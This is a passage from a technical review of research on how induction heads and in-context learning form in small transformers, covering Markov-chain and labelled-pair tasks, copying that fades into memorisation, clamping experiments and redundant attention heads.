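*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises Edelman and colleagues for assuming unlimited data and not exploring what happens when the distribution of chains changes. The first criticism is fair, because every training sequence came from a new chain, so the models could not memorise chains. The second is a little harsh, since Edelman and colleagues did test their models on two other distributions.

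Gibson and colleagues drew a fixed set of ten-symbol chains before training and generated all the sequences from them. With fewer than about 94 chains, their two-layer transformers did not form an induction head, but learned to recognise which chain had produced a sequence and used that chain's transition table, stored in the weights. With more chains, the induction head formed abruptly. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, however, it was temporary, and with enough further training the model switched to memorisation.

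The memorising circuit also has a previous-token head, but its second layer averages information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence instead of looking for matches. When Gibson and colleagues took this average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain. So a previous-token head alone does not show that a model is doing induction, at least when the training data come from a limited number of sources.

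The threshold of 94 seems to depend on which circuit starts to develop first, not on which eventually performs better. Near the threshold, some runs quickly formed an induction head, while others trained on the same chains had not formed one after 50,000 updates. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of previous-token attention, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. These results are perhaps the clearest evidence from invented text that a competing solution can prevent induction heads from forming, though the competing solution here is memorisation, not the single-token counting that Edelman and colleagues had in mind.

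### What the two kinds of text leave out

Like natural language, the Shakespeare text mixes permanent and temporary associations, but it separates them more sharply. Within a sequence, a trigger is always followed by the same character. With uniform outputs, knowing that character doesn't help predict what will follow the trigger in the next sequence. In a novel, "Mrs" is usually followed by one of a few surnames, and some surnames are more common than others across books. Individual characters in the Shakespeare text also have no meanings, so a model can't benefit from matching similar tokens, as many heads in large language models do.

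The Markov text has graded uncertainty but only three symbols. In a sequence of 100 positions, each symbol occurs about 33 times on average, which is plenty of data for estimating what follows it. By contrast, a name in a news article may have appeared only once before, in which case literal copying and bigram counting give the same prediction. The Markov task also gives the model nothing useful to store in its weights about particular symbols, so it can't show when a model relies on its weights and when it relies on context.

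Neither text has topics, grammar, long quotations or any other structure beyond its short-range rules. Repetition depends on the transition probabilities and doesn't vary independently, so it is hard to say how much of it a model needs. Aoyama and colleagues later used Markov text in which they could set the amount and reliability of repetition separately.

Some newer tasks correct weaknesses in earlier ones. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) mixes 16 common tokens with 64 rare ones and tests separately how well the model uses its context and how well it recalls what is stored in its weights. In the first test all tokens are rare, so the model can find the answer only in the context. In the second all tokens are common and the relevant pair is missing from the context, so the model has to rely on its weights. A training run takes 250 updates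 and less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, so it is easy to repeat with many settings.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) varies the distance between the trigger and the place where the model needs it. If this distance were always the same, a head could find the answer by position, without comparing tokens. The paper's analysis indicates that the diversity of these distances in the training data influences whether a model learns this positional shortcut or an induction head. The distances vary widely in natural text, so models trained on it are probably less likely to learn the shortcut than models trained on a carelessly designed synthetic task.

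## Labelled examples: when copying competes with memorising

In the Shakespeare text of Bietti and colleagues, memory and context are useful for different characters. With labelled examples, researchers can make both useful for the same prediction. The model sees several items, each followed by its label, and then has to predict the label of a last item, the query. If an item of the same class appeared earlier, the model can copy its label, which is in-context learning. If each class keeps the same label throughout training, the model can also remember the label and ignore the context, which is in-weights learning. Both give the right answer, so researchers cannot tell from the training loss which one a model is using.

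### The task and its two tests

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built such a task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence has eight pairs of an image and a label, followed by the query image. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's class appears in three of the eight pairs. A second class also appears in three, so the model can't succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the images are drawn at random, and the query's class is rarely among them.

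To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the model four drawings from each of two classes it had never seen, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the classes at random in every sequence. Guessing between the two labels is right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the query's class out of the context, where guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

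Copying the label takes an induction circuit because an image and its label occupy different positions. Suppose the context contains a drawing of "ж" followed by the label 31, and the query is another drawing of "ж". The query matches the earlier drawing, but the answer is one position after it. A previous-token head must therefore copy information about the "ж" to the position of 31, where an induction head can find it. This is the usual A B … A pattern, except that the two drawings must match despite differences in handwriting.

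Two layers are needed when each item and its label are separate tokens. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) put each item and its label into a single token, and one layer was enough because the position that matches the query already holds the label.

### Which training data favour copying

Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers and varied the data. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90% of the sequences bursty, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same two effects. Each class appears less often when there are more of them, but this only partly explains the weaker in-weights learning. Even after the same number of exposures per class, the model with 1,600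 classes was much slower to memorise the labels.

Two other changes made the labels less predictable from memory. In one, each class had several possible labels, and one was chosen at random for each sequence. In the other, the drawings within a class varied more. Both changes strengthened in-context learning. The second result surprised Chan and colleagues, because varied drawings also make it harder to match the query to an example. The variation apparently hampers memorising more than it hampers matching.

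In all these experiments, the better the model learned one strategy, the worse it learned the other. Large language models clearly use both, so Chan and colleagues tried making some classes much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. In a Zipfian distribution, the class with rank $x$ has a frequency proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew, and all classes are equally common when $\alpha = 0$.

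With 12,800 classes and an exponent of 1, the models both copied labels for new classes and remembered the labels of the ten most common ones. This may be because, at exponent 1, the model sees a few classes often enough to memorise them, while most draws still come from classes that are too rare for that. The ten most common classes supply 0.08% of the draws at exponent 0, about 29% at exponent 1 and about 94% at exponent 2. The models did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best exponent to vary with the training setup.

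In-context learning depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never did better than chance on the in-context test.

### A network small enough to inspect

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not look for induction heads. Reddy (2024) found them using a smaller version of the task, described in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. Each item is a random vector made by adding noise to a fixed vector for its class. There are 32 labels, and each sequence has eight item-label pairs. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. The number of classes, the repetitions within a sequence, the variation within classes and the Zipf exponent had much the same effects as in the 12-layer models.

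If any of the training sequences were non-bursty, Reddy's network always ended up memorising. This makes sense because copying can't solve those sequences, so it can't reach the lowest possible loss. By contrast, Chan and colleagues' models learned to copy when 10% of the sequences were non-bursty, perhaps only because the runs were too short for memorising to take over.

To watch the circuit form, Reddy made 80% of the training sequences from entirely new classes, so that only the context could help. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. Reddy tracked four quantities, averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

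| Quantity | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability of predicting some label from the context | Slow phase |
| Query's total attention to the labels (layer 2) | Slow phase |
| Attention from each token to the one before it (layer 1) | At the jump |
| Query's attention to the correct label (layer 2) | At the jump |

During the slow phase, the model learns to guess among the labels in its context. If the eight labels are all different, choosing one of them at random is right 1/8 of the time instead of 1/32, and the loss falls from 3.47 to 2.08 nats. The previous-token head and the induction head then appear together.

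Reddy next asked which of the early changes the circuit needs. He replaced the two attention layers with three adjustable numbers: how strongly each position attends to the previous one, how strongly the query matches a recorded item, and how strongly the query prefers labels in general. The jump still occurred when he fixed the third number at zero, so the circuit doesn't need a general preference for labels. The other two numbers describe only an induction head, and together with the classifier they reproduced all the effects of the data seen in the full network. This is strong evidence that burstiness, class numbers and skew act through the formation of an induction head, at least in this task.

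The benefit of guessing only among the labels in the context matters more. When Reddy used only eight labels, every label appeared in every context, so this strategy was no better than guessing among all of them. Only two of six runs found the circuit, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution.

A simplified formula for the loss shows how this early learning helps. With $N$ pairs and $L$ labels,

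$$\text{loss}=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

Here $p$ is the strength of previous-token attention, $m$ the strength of matching, and $c$ how strongly the classifier turns the labels it receives into a prediction. The correct label leads the other labels in the context by $z$ and the absent labels by $z'$. All three parameters start at zero.

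At that point $z$ is zero whatever $c$ is, but $z'$ grows with $c$, so the classifier can learn by itself to rule out the absent labels. Increasing $m$ lowers the loss only once $c$ is positive, and increasing $p$ only once $m$ is positive. Each parameter then makes the others more useful, and the loss drops sharply. If $L=N$, there are no absent labels to rule out and the first step has no gradient. Bietti and colleagues found the same order of learning (output, then second-layer attention, then first-layer attention) in a quite different task.

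### Speed or capacity

Data with many classes might favour copying because the model lacks the capacity to memorise them all. Nguyen and Reddy tested this with their single-token format, using 100 labelled items per context and two possible labels. The network memorised the item-label pairs when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 of them, and learned to copy when it had far more. Near that threshold, runs that differed only in their random seed either memorised or learned to copy, with few results in between.

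The network did have enough capacity, since its classifier could eventually memorise at least 50,000 pairs. Nguyen and Reddy instead attribute the threshold to whether the network memorises the pairs before it learns to copy. The time needed to memorise $K$ pairs grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying is proportional to the context length $N$ and doesn't depend on $K$. If memorising finishes first, it removes the errors that would have driven the network to learn copying. Setting the two times equal predicts that the threshold grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, which means that doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The agreement is convincing because the 0.7 came from separate experiments on the classifier alone.

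Chance imbalances in the labels also helped the network start learning to copy. When one label happens to be more common in a context, the answer is slightly more likely to be that label, so the network learns to use the labels in the context before it can match items. When every context had exactly 50 of each label, far more runs failed to learn copying.

Capacity can still matter in other tasks. In the Markov task of Gibson and colleagues, speed sets only the lower threshold, and a separate, model-dependent limit determines whether memorisation dominates in the long run.

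### Copying that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 updates. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran the same kind of training for up to 50 million. They made every sequence bursty, so copying alone could solve the task. In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then declined, although the training loss was still falling.

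Singh and colleagues repeated this with different models and data:

| Change | In-context accuracy at its peak | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent 1 | Reached much later | Slower |
| Zipf exponent 2 | No in-context learning | – |

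They also replaced the images with clustered token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. Copying again appeared and faded, this time sooner. This shows that the effect isn't limited to handwriting, though the task still used labelled pairs.

The most effective remedy in 2023 was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A moderate penalty stopped the decline throughout the runs, but left the models with little or no in-weights learning. It worked when applied to the MLP layers or the image encoder, but not to attention alone. Since earlier research had located stored facts in MLP layers, this suggests that the penalty preserved copying by restraining memorisation. The remedy may not be dependable, because *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) reports that a transformer with L2 regularisation did worse than an ordinary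 one on a similar task, while a new architecture kept both copying and memorisation.

In Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of the fading, memorising becomes very slow once copying works, because errors are rare, but it doesn't stop. As the predictions come to depend more on memorised labels, copying contributes less, and a penalty on the attention weights gradually erases it. In their simplified model, copying fades only with such a penalty. The 2023 models lost it without any regularisation, so something else must have favoured memorising there. Singh and colleagues suspected that the cause was imperfect matching. Softmax attention always leaves some weight on the wrong positions, so copying retains a small error that memorised labels could avoid.

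Reddy saw no fading in his own two-layer network. He suggests that the much larger models, trained on a finite set of images, may have slowly memorised those images.

### Strategy coopetition

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only model whose circuits they could examine. Each sequence had two image-label pairs and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes.

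Singh and colleagues found that the strategy which replaces copying depends on both memory and context. The model learns which label goes with which character, but can use this knowledge only to select from the labels in the context. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning. Suppose that a character X has had the label 24 throughout training. At the end of training, the model chose 24 for X even when the context paired 24 with some other character, and in such tests it preferred the right label to the other one 98.7% of the time. But when the right label was missing from the context, the model was right only 0.08% of the time.

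A test with swapped labels shows which strategy dominates. If X was labelled 24 and Y was labelled 25 in training, but the context swaps these labels, copying gives 25 for X and the stored association gives 24. The models first output 25 and later 24. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

The second layer hardly changed during the switch. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the run and gave each the second layer from the end of training. After the initial plateau, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like the originals. When they instead held the first layer at an earlier checkpoint, the behaviour stayed as it had been at that checkpoint. The first-layer heads had stopped attending to the previous token and started attending to their own position. The label's position therefore no longer contained information about the preceding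 image, and the second-layer heads stopped doing induction and matched the query to the label itself. On ordinary training sequences both strategies lead to the same label, so second-layer attention there would not have revealed the difference.

This sharing also explains why copying appears at all if the model eventually abandons it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences with shuffled labels, which only copying can solve. One might expect copying to develop fastest there, but the model got stuck on a long plateau. When they supplied the second layer and output weights from a finished run on the ordinary task, it learned quickly. (Several of the same researchers had already used a related method, clamping, to study how induction circuits form on this kind of data.)

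The finished run had gone through a copying phase, which might have shaped its second layer. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took second layers from a model trained only on sequences where copying was useless. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled another model to learn copying, but earlier and later ones did not. When they switched the model itself to ordinary bursty data late in its training, copying never emerged. The slower strategy thus helps build the layer that copying needs, but prevents copying if it develops too far first. Game theory calls this mix of cooperation and rivalry "coopetition".

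A small mathematical model has the same features. It learns four vectors by gradient descent on

$$\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

where the starred vectors are the targets and $\otimes$ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its rival needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, and the last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete for the first. Since $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, copying is quicker to learn. But even perfect copying leaves the first bracket at $\mu$ (0.1 in the simulations), so the loss can still fall by learning $d$. In the simulations copying develops first and then disappears. With $\mu=0$, it stays.

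This led to the prediction that copying should last in real models if it can be made as accurate as the competing strategy. Singh and colleagues put an exact duplicate of the query image in the context, while keeping 20 drawings per class across the training set. Copying then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer setup from 2023. The result supports the earlier suspicion that copying lost because matching was imperfect.

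Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a GPT-2 model in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. On three collections of photographs and textures, bursty sequences produced no in-context learning until they contained exact copies of the query image. On Omniglot, one exact copy was enough, and it worked better than three different drawings of the same character. They conclude that burstiness is not essential, which is right if burstiness means several examples of the query's class, but the model still needs one relevant example to copy from.

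This need not contradict Chan and colleagues, who found the least in-context learning when each class had a single, unchanging image. Using one image per class made both matching and memorising easier, whereas exact copies within a sequence, combined with many different images across the training set, make only matching easier.

### When the answer is not in the context

A prompt that lists France and Paris, then Japan and Tokyo, and ends with Italy does not contain the answer. The examples only show what kind of answer to give. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) adapted Reddy's task to study this. It used three "tasks", each a different fixed assignment of labels to the same 64 classes. A context has four labelled items from one task, and the query's class usually isn't among them. The model therefore has to store all three assignments and use the examples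 to select the one that applies.

A two-layer network with one head per layer learned this in three stages:

1. Accuracy levelled off at 30–40%. Both layers attended only to the query, so the model could do little better than choose one of the query's three possible labels.
2. It rose to about 75% when the first layer began to attend to the labels in the context, still without regard to the items they belonged to.
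3. It reached 100% when the first layer bound each item to its label and the second layer gathered information from these bound pairs.

Labels help even without their items, which is odd. Minegishi and colleagues explain this for a simpler case with two tasks, $K$ classes and $K$ labels, where each label belongs to only one class per task. The query then has two possible answers. If one of them appears in the context, it already belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, which gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched these predictions almost exactly. The explanation doesn't transfer directly to the main experiment, where 64 classes share 32 labels, so a label in the context doesn't rule out any answer. The model may instead be using differences in how common each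 label is in each task.

The second-stage circuit could also explain why large language models often do nearly as well with random labels in a prompt as with correct ones. In the small network, accuracy with shuffled labels rose in the second stage. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that large models have the same circuit.

When there was only one task and the query's class always appeared in the context, the same network formed an ordinary induction head in a single jump. The final circuit for three tasks has a similar first layer, where a previous-token head binds each pair, but its second layer combines several pairs instead of retrieving one label. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, one developed the query-only circuit while the other developed the full one, and accuracy rose smoothly, so a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes inside a model. They also examined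 GPT2-XL, a trained language model with 48 layers, on a sentiment task and found more binding attention in early layers and more attention to labels later. This is consistent with the small network's circuit, but it is weak evidence because they averaged over all the heads in a layer and didn't test what any of them contributed.

### From pairs to running text

The parts of the circuit carry over most directly. The order in which they form also seems fairly general, since it appears in both Reddy's labelled pairs and the Shakespeare text. Copying should develop more readily, with any kind of data, when the context often contains the answer and the weights can't easily store it.

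The pair format also simplifies the task in other ways. Items and labels alternate, the labels come from a closed list, and the model is usually trained on only one prediction per sequence, so choosing any label from the context is an unusually good first guess. In running text, the model makes a prediction at every position, and most earlier tokens are not candidates. The two-layer results can also depend on details of the architecture. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments, copying emerged with learned position embeddings but not with two other common position schemes.

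Whether copying fades probably depends most on the format, because stored labels can replace copying completely only if they never change. A language model can learn that a surname usually follows "Mrs", but this doesn't tell it which surname a new novel will use, so copying stays useful however long the model trains. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet documented copying fading in large language models. They attributed this to the many rare words in language, although in their experiments rare items only delayed the fading. The lasting usefulness of copying seems at least as good an explanation.

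Tasks whose answers can't be copied from the context are another reason not to treat induction heads as the basis of all in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that a language model can learn such tasks from natural text even when its training rewards copying much less.

Burstiness is less clearly defined in language. *Contrast Matters* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, because examples in a real prompt can be more or less related to the query. It finds that the context must also include contrasting examples, or the model will just copy labels indiscriminately. In the pair task, a repeated class always appears with its label, whereas a word repeated in an article may be followed by a different word each time. That kind of repetition doesn't help an induction head predict the next word.

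## Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

In the experiments on labelled pairs, the previous-token head and the induction head appear together, just as the loss drops, so the timing doesn't show which part was delaying the others. If attention to the previous token and accuracy jump at the same checkpoint, the attention may have caused the jump in accuracy, or both may have depended on a third part that nobody measured. Removing a head from the finished model doesn't help much. Barez and colleagues point out that such an ablation shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

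A causal answer requires changing the training run itself. Two experiments described earlier did this. Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the architecture with smeared keys, and Bietti and colleagues kept some matrices at their random starting values until update 300. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, went further and gave the model finished parts from the first update. They call this clamping. They fix chosen activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a sequence, at ideal values throughout training, and let gradient descent learn the rest. If the model still goes through a plateau when it has a perfect previous-token head, the lack of one can't be the only cause. (The idea comes from optogenetics, a technique in neuroscience for controlling particular neurons with light.)

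### A task that only copying can solve

Each sequence in Singh and colleagues' experiments contains two labelled Omniglot characters and a query, a format they kept for their 2025 experiments. The default setting has 50 classes, with one image each, and five labels. Every sequence pairs images with labels at random, so memorising the pairs does not help, and no other strategy competes with using the labels in the context. The transformer has two attention-only layers with eight heads each. A run takes about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so retraining the model for every question is practical.

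Random guessing among five labels is right 20% of the time. The model first learned to split its prediction evenly between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss stayed there for a while, then dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also worked on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had learned a general copying rule.

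The drop coincided with a rise in what Singh and colleagues call induction strength, the query's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction strength. Head 3 developed it first and became the strongest.

### Five computations, three subcircuits

Take the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where the letters are images and the digits are labels. To predict 0, an induction circuit has to do five things:

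1. A first-layer head attends from the label 0 to the image before it.
2. The head copies information about that image into the residual stream at 0.
3. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream. At 0, the key must come from the copied image and the value from the label itself.
4. It matches the query, image A, to the key that holds the same image.
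5. It copies the label it has found to the output.

Singh and colleagues clamped different combinations of these steps. They kept only Head 3 active in the second layer because a model with this one head still shows a plateau and a sudden drop.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Steps 2–5 | Much the same |
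| The whole previous-token head (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3–5 | Plateau, then a drop lasting a little over a third as long |
| Copying to the output (step 5 and the values in step 3) | Finding the right label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting a quarter as long |
| Finding the right label (steps 1, 2 and 4, and the queries and keys in step 3) | Copying to the output | Smooth |
| The previous-token head and copying to the output | Query-key matching | Nearly smooth |

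In the smooth curves, the loss falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off exponentially, as expected when a single part learns by itself. A remaining plateau suggests that at least two of the unfinished parts still depend on each other to learn.

On this basis, Singh and colleagues group the five steps into three subcircuits: previous-token copying (steps 1 and 2), query-key matching (step 4 and the queries and keys in step 3) and copying the label to the output (step 5 and the values in step 3). Researchers had often suspected that the first two caused the drop and assumed that the third was easy to learn. But supplying the third with a clamp shortens the drop considerably, so its effect isn't negligible. This agrees with Bietti and colleagues' experiments, where the output matrix had to be learned first.

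The result for step 1 is the most surprising. Supplying the previous-token attention pattern from the start barely changed the timing, even though attending to the previous token accounted for almost all of a trained previous-token head's usefulness in the replication that Scherlis reported. The pattern made little difference because the head still had to learn what to write, and the second layer had to learn to read it.

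The evidence for the first subcircuit, previous-token copying, is less complete than for the other two. None of the clamps left it as the only part to learn, so there is no curve showing that it is learned smoothly by itself. Supplying it does make the drop much sharper, which is good evidence that it contributes to the delay.

### Why they fixed activations instead of weights

One way to supply a finished previous-token head is to load trained weights and freeze them. Singh and colleagues did this with the first layers of three models that had started from different random weights. All three layers contained working previous-token heads, but the new model learned much faster with the layer that came from its own starting weights than with either of the others. Each layer stored the previous token in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions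 to read.

Fixing activations avoids this problem. To supply the whole previous-token head, Singh and colleagues run the model twice on each sequence. In the first pass, the second layer receives A A 0 B A instead of A 0 B 1 A, so that each middle position holds the token before it, and they save the resulting attention patterns. In the second pass, the second layer receives the original sequence but attends according to the saved patterns. To supply the copying step, they use the query's attention scores for the two labels as the model's logits for those labels.

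The first of these clamps makes the task a little too easy because the label and the copied image arrive in separate passes. An ordinary model adds them together in one vector, and its second layer has to separate them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and reasonably argue that it makes the remaining plateau more informative.

In their 2025 work on copying and a slower competing strategy, Singh and colleagues froze the trained weights of the second layer and the output. The speed-up they found may therefore depend partly on how well these weights suited the new model's first layer.

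### How smooth parts add up to a sudden drop

To explain the plateau, Singh and colleagues use a forerunner of their four-vector model. It has three vectors, one for each subcircuit, and the loss depends only on their product:

$$L=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^*b_j^*c_k^*-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2$$

As before, the starred vectors are the targets. Replacing each vector with a single number and setting every target to 1 gives a version that one can follow by hand:

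$$L=\frac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-(1-abc)\,bc$$

The gradient on $a$ contains the factor $bc$, so $a$ learns slowly while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, the gradient on $a$ has magnitude of about 0.01. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises this to 0.9, which is 90 times as large. The table gives the time each version takes for all the numbers to reach 0.9, measured as the number of updates multiplied by a small learning rate.

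| Left to learn | Initial gradient on $a$, starting at 0.1 | Time, starting at 0.1 | Time, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.01 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| $a$ only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

When all three parts are left to learn, the numbers take 8.1 of the 9.5 time units to grow from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38 in that time, then drops to 0.04 in the remaining 1.4 units. Every part improves throughout, but for most of the run the product of the three numbers is too small to reduce the loss much.

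The last column shows that smaller starting values hardly slow one part learning by itself, but make three parts about ten times slower. Singh and colleagues prove that when all three vectors are zero, the gradient vanishes and the model is at a saddle point, from which the loss goes down in some directions and up in others. In a downward direction, a step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for two vectors. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are one millionth and one ten-thousandth, so each additional part makes the saddle harder to leave.

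The product model explains the shape of the loss curve well, but it is an analogy. Reddy derived his three-parameter loss from the labelled-pair task, whereas nothing in the product model comes from softmax attention. Its three parts are also interchangeable, which they aren't in a transformer. A transformer that predicts both labels in the context equally has already learned to move labels to the output, before it can select the correct one. It may move them by a different route from the one it uses at the end of training, because Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output before the drop and hardly at all at the end.

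The product model also shows why measurements at checkpoints can mislead. Suppose we train all three numbers as usual and, at each checkpoint, temporarily set $b$ and $c$ to 1 and calculate the loss. The resulting curve still has a plateau and a drop, even though this measurement seems to isolate $a$, because $a$ received almost no gradient while $b$ and $c$ were small.

The same thing happened in the transformer. When Singh and colleagues gave the second-layer head perfect attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, copying to the output still seemed to be learned suddenly. When they supplied perfect attention throughout training, the model learned copying smoothly. The checkpoint measurement correctly showed that copying was learned earlier than the rest, but it did not show that copying had no interacting parts of its own. Measuring at checkpoints still takes less computation when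 the checkpoints already exist. A clamped run takes about three times as much computation per iteration, though it may need far fewer iterations.

Singh and colleagues tested how accurate matching must be before copying becomes easy to learn. They clamped a second-layer head at different levels of accuracy, for example with 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. The closer the two shares were to equal, the more the smooth curve returned to the usual plateau and drop. Learning was smooth even when the head attended only to the wrong label, because the model copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one.

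Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report hidden progress of this kind in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Attention improved during the plateau before the loss did, and intervening on attention considerably changed the plateau's length. This supports the general idea that learning proceeds slowly before it shows in the loss, but not the specific division into three subcircuits.

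### More classes and more labels cause different delays

Induction heads formed later when Singh and colleagues increased either the number of classes or the number of labels. The overall loss curves do not show that the two delays have different causes. To separate the causes, the researchers again clamped two of the three subcircuits and let the model learn the third.

With more classes, query-key matching took longer to learn, while copying to the output took about as long as before. Adding labels made copying much slower to learn but did not affect matching. This makes sense, because more classes mean more images to tell apart, and more labels mean more labels to reproduce precisely. When Singh and colleagues supplied only the previous-token head and treated the whole induction head as one unit, both changes slowed learning, so the separate effects on matching and copying were no longer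 visible.

The results held for most random starting weights, although in some runs 15 labels took no longer than 10.

Adding classes strengthened in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments, where it also made the labels harder to memorise. The clamping task has nothing to memorise, so adding classes only makes matching harder. But Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to learn to copy didn't depend on the number of items. Their items were random vectors, which are easy to tell apart, whereas a larger set of handwritten characters probably contains more that look alike.

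Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a few labels to tens of thousands of tokens. In text, the items to match and the items to copy also come from the same vocabulary, so a larger one could slow both subcircuits.

### Spare heads

Switching off Head 3 in the finished model lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and switching off any other single second-layer head made almost no difference. These ablations alone would suggest that the other seven heads do nothing and that even Head 3 isn't very important.

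In the opposite test, Singh and colleagues switched off every second-layer head except Head 3, and accuracy was still 98%. Head 2 alone reached 75%. The seven heads other than Head 3 together did about as well as Head 3 alone, and the loss fell steadily as the heads were switched back on one by one. Several heads performed the same function, and their contributions added up.

The model needs only one induction head to learn the task. When Singh and colleagues trained it with a single second-layer head from the start, it reached nearly perfect accuracy with each of the eight, but the loss dropped later than in the full model. Head 3, the first to emerge in the full model, also learned fastest alone, so the order of emergence may depend on how quickly each head can reduce the loss. The rest of the order didn't match. For example, Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was the third slowest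 when trained alone. Adding any one of the other heads to Head 3 brought the loss curve close to that of the full model.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the later heads form to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, and got mixed results. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, made almost no mistakes on those labels. But the sequences that Head 3 got wrong tended to be hard for the other heads too, which one would not expect if the later heads specialized in correcting its errors.

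The first layer also had redundancy, with three heads that attended to the previous token. One of them fed three induction heads in the second layer, and the strongest induction head could use any of the three previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues describe this wiring as many-to-many. Their best pair of heads, one from each layer, reached 90% accuracy as long as they kept the second layer's values intact.

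That condition is important, because the other five first-layer heads turned out to have a job of their own. Singh and colleagues switched off one group of heads at a time and held either the second layer's attention patterns or its values at their original settings:

| First-layer heads switched off | Accuracy, attention patterns kept | Accuracy, values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
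| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly affect where the second layer attends, as in the standard description, while the other five first-layer heads affect what it copies. This differs from the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues, where the first layer mattered mostly through the keys. The role of the other five heads in copying may explain why learning slowed severely when Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, which left none to help with copying.

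Redundancy also shows up in pretrained language models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that switching off a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repeated text, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 1,024 heads, it took switching off a group of 443 heads to remove 97% of the gain.

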